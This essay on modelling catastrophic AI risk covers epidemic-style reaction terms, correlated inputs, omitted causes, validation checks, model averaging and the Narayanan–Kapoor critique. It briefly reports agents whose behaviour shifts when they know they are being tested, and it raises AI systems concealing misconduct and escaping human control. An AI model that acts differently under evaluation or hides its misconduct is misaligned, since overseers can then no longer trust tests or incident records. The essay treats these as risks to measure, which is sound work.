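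It is not obvious whether agents will do better or worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

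Evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer than it is. Researchers can measure the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, and OpenAI has started to track it. But researchers can measure it only for behaviour that occurs in real use often enough to count. Tests may provide the only data on attempts to escape human control.

### People who respond to the forecast

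A forecast of harm can lead people to prevent it. Governments cut CFC emissions partly because of the ozone forecasts. The modellers had allowed for such cuts by treating emissions as an input.

A reader of an essay on AI forecasts, discussed below, doubts that this approach can work for AI. Climate modellers can describe a world without mitigation because companies have little reason of their own to cut carbon dioxide. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so it is hard to define AI development without safety work. This is a problem for estimating the risk "if we do nothing". It is less of a problem for a forecast about a particular system, with its safeguards and use specified, because that forecast doesn't have to describe a world without mitigation.

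But people also react during the period that a forecast covers. Defenders install fixes, attackers change tactics, and companies withdraw products. Epidemic models can handle such reactions, although some people conclude that no model can. The spread of a disease depends on how people behave, and people change their behaviour when they see others dying.

In a standard epidemic model, the number of people that each infected person infects early in an outbreak is:

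R = b / g

Here b is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and g is the rate at which infected people recover. The outbreak grows if R is above 1. To include a reaction, a modeller can let b fall as the number of daily deaths, D, rises:

b = b₀ / (1 + D / 100)

Suppose R is 3 when nobody is worried. At 100 deaths a day, people halve their risky contacts and R falls to 1.5. At 200 deaths a day, R is 1, so the outbreak stops growing even though most people have never had the disease. If people were half as sensitive to deaths, R would not fall to 1 until there were 400 deaths a day. The public's reaction matters as much as the biology, and the model represents it with one extra term.

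Modelling is therefore still possible when people react, but someone has to measure how they react. Health agencies count deaths, and modellers can observe how people respond to successive waves of a disease. Nobody has comparable data on how governments and companies respond to severe AI accidents. Unlike a virus, a criminal can also read the forecast and plan around it, and a sufficiently capable AI system might too.

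Modellers could copy each variable for every month. They could also simulate many attackers and defenders individually, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests. A third option is to keep the model fixed between frequent rebuilds, but experts doubted that the field has the people and money for that.

### Components that depend on one another

A risk model with n inputs has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs that might be related, or 45 pairs for ten inputs. The equations in the ozone models already contained such links, so modellers did not have to estimate them one by one. Reactor engineers could trace many of the links in a plant through its wiring and pipes.

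For AI, the system's general ability may be a shared cause that accounts for many of the 45 correlations between the ten inputs. If it were the only link, a modeller would need only each input's correlation with general ability, so ten numbers would replace 45. The correlation between any two inputs would be the product of their correlations with general ability. For example, if those were 0.9 and 0.8, the two inputs would have a correlation of 0.72 with each other.

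This shortcut fails when the link comes from something other than the AI's capability. For example, more successful attacks may attract more police attention, however capable the AI is. Each such link needs its own estimate. Dependence is an old problem, but AI researchers lack an equivalent of the wiring diagram that made it manageable for reactors.

### Mechanisms that nobody has included

Every case in the table has a known or likely omission in its list of causes. Carlsmith allowed for omissions from his own premises by adding a percentage point or two for other routes. The ozone models lacked reactions on cloud particles, and the 1975 reactor trees lacked some dependencies that engineers recognised later.

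*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, came out of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its contributors include Murray, Jackson and Lohn, who build such models themselves. According to the paper, a model covers only some of the possible routes to harm, so many current methods may give a lower bound on the risk. SaferAI's cyberattack models, for instance, cover nine of 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack. A lower bound can help someone compare two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe.

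A model's total is a lower bound only if its estimates for the included routes are not too high. Suppose a model covers three routes and gives each a 1% chance, for a total of about 3%. If the true chance of each is 0.1% and the missing routes add 0.5%, the real total is 0.8%, well below the model's 3%. Leaving out defences can also make the total too high. When ozone modellers added the expected growth of methane and carbon dioxide, the forecast loss shrank and in some models disappeared.

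Engineers in other industries do not rely on a complete list of possible failures. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine calculated probabilities with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely a failure seems. For example, the containment building at Three Mile Island held in an accident that nobody had predicted, because its ability to hold did not depend on which sequence of failures had melted the core.

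An AI developer can set fixed limits around a model, such as denying it access to certain tools. Guaranteeing how the model will behave is much harder, because developers do not design its internal logic by hand. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into provably safe AI systems.

### No catastrophe to check against

Flood insurers can compare their models with flood records. AI modellers have no catastrophes to count and few well-documented near misses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the resulting dilemma: nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes, but the purpose of the model is to help people avoid those outcomes. The workshop did not settle what standard of validation would be good enough. It did identify several partial checks:

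- In sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes one input and sees how far the result moves. If it hardly moves, an error in that input matters less.
- Shapley values divide a result among its inputs by averaging what each one adds over every order of adding them. Suppose better tools alone add $20 million of damage, more attackers alone add $50 million, and both together add $80 million. Tools then get $25 million and attackers $55 million. If the ranking stays the same whichever experts supply the numbers, the model is at least coherent.
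- A randomised trial can test one part of a model. Researchers give some novice hackers access to an AI system, compare their results with those of a group without it, and see whether the difference matches the model's estimate.

Only the trial compares the model with the real world, so a risk model could pass the other two checks even if every probability in it were ten times too high. Trials may also become more important, because criminals are adopting AI and it will be harder to observe attacks made without it.

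Participants also wanted modellers to record the assumption and evidence behind each number. Modellers would then know which numbers to revisit when a company releases a much more capable model or someone documents a new kind of attack. Most participants preferred updating after such events to updating on a fixed yearly schedule.

Reactor engineers partly solved the same problem by studying near misses, and loss of control may also come in degrees. Uuk and colleagues describe a three-level scale by Stix and colleagues. Deviations do little harm and are easy to stop, bounded loss of control is severe but can be stopped, and strict loss of control is severe and very hard to stop. Researchers could count events at the lower levels and study how often they get worse.

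However, Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe scenarios people may not be able to detect an incident at all, or trace it to an AI system. If AI systems conceal some of their misconduct, which a stuck valve cannot do, a record of near misses will mostly contain failures by systems that are less skilful at hiding them, and it could make the worst outcomes look rarer than they are. Better record-keeping alone will not remove this new difficulty.

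### Several models instead of one

Since no single model can meet all these objections, the workshop's participants increasingly agreed that the field should expect to use several, each suited to different questions. A regulator deciding whether a danger has crossed a threshold needs a model that is precise around that threshold, while one choosing between safeguards needs a model that represents how each safeguard works.

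Several models can also answer the same question, as they do in weather forecasting, climate science and epidemiology. One way to combine them is Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that predicted past observations well:

combined probability = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Here p is each model's forecast and w is its weight. Suppose two models start with equal weights. The first had given a 60% chance to what happened last year, and the second had given it 20%. Their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. If they now put the chance of a serious incident at 2% and 10%, the combined figure is:

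0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

In weather forecasting this has produced well-calibrated probabilities, because forecasters get new outcomes every day to set the weights with. There are no such outcomes for an AI catastrophe, so the weights would still be based on opinion, and the answer here would be 6%. Modellers could set the weights by how well each model predicts smaller incidents, but a model that predicts those well may not predict a catastrophe well.

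Modellers can compare several models as well as average them. Two models may give very different estimates of the yearly damage but the same ranking of three safeguards, and the ranking is enough for many decisions. Where the results differ, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible.

Agreement among models is convincing only if they could have produced different results. The leading ozone models of 1985 came from separate groups, but all of them lacked the reactions on cloud particles, so comparing them could not have revealed the Antarctic hole. Many AI risk models also depend on the same few benchmarks and a small pool of experts. Lohn similarly argues that two experts who have read the same articles do not provide two independent pieces of evidence, so an analyst should combine their views with something closer to an average than to a sum.

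### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not use existential-risk probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic and reject each of them for AI.

**Past frequencies.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Human extinction by AI has no comparable group of past events. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

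**Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any that people have seen hit the Earth. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates are possible only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event.

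Forecasters who can't explain a number might ask us to trust it because they have been right before. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also show that a track record cannot reveal who is right about rare events. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second greatly exaggerates very small risks. But the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. If e is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is roughly:

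1/e⁴ with the logarithmic score, or 1/e⁶ with the Brier score

These are two common ways of grading forecasts. With e at 0.01, the answers are about 100 million and a trillion.

Their political argument builds on this. Restricting AI development is costly, and they think a government should not limit people's freedom based on a number nobody can justify. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

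One reader replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible principle about who has to persuade whom, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

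Defenders of forecasting also argue that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can check who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects. Their calculation shows why the argument does not extend to tiny probabilities, and I see no good rebuttal.

Their claim about theory is too strong. Nuclear plants also depend on people, who misread instruments and leave valves closed. The Reactor Safety Study included such errors, and its central estimate was within about a factor of five of the later worldwide record, so human involvement alone does not rule out a useful calculation. Rasmussen's team had records of component failures and a known plant design to combine them with. It left out sabotage, for which it had neither.

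More data of the existing kind would not close the gap for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far, much as others have done with terrorist attacks. But there are too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about. Small asteroids, by contrast, are a guide to large ones because the same physics governs both.

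The objections to the probabilities are therefore strong against a single figure for extinction by 2100, but much weaker against a conditional forecast whose steps researchers can measure. The objections also do not justify ignoring the danger. Uuk and colleagues point out that risks with complicated causes tend to have weaker evidence than equally dangerous risks with simple causes, so a regulator who demands the same standard of proof for both will neglect the complicated ones. They advise adjusting the standard to the type of risk. Taken too far, this advice would excuse a lack of evidence for any alarming claim, so a regulator who lowers the standard for the whole argument still has reason to keep it high for the steps that someone could test.
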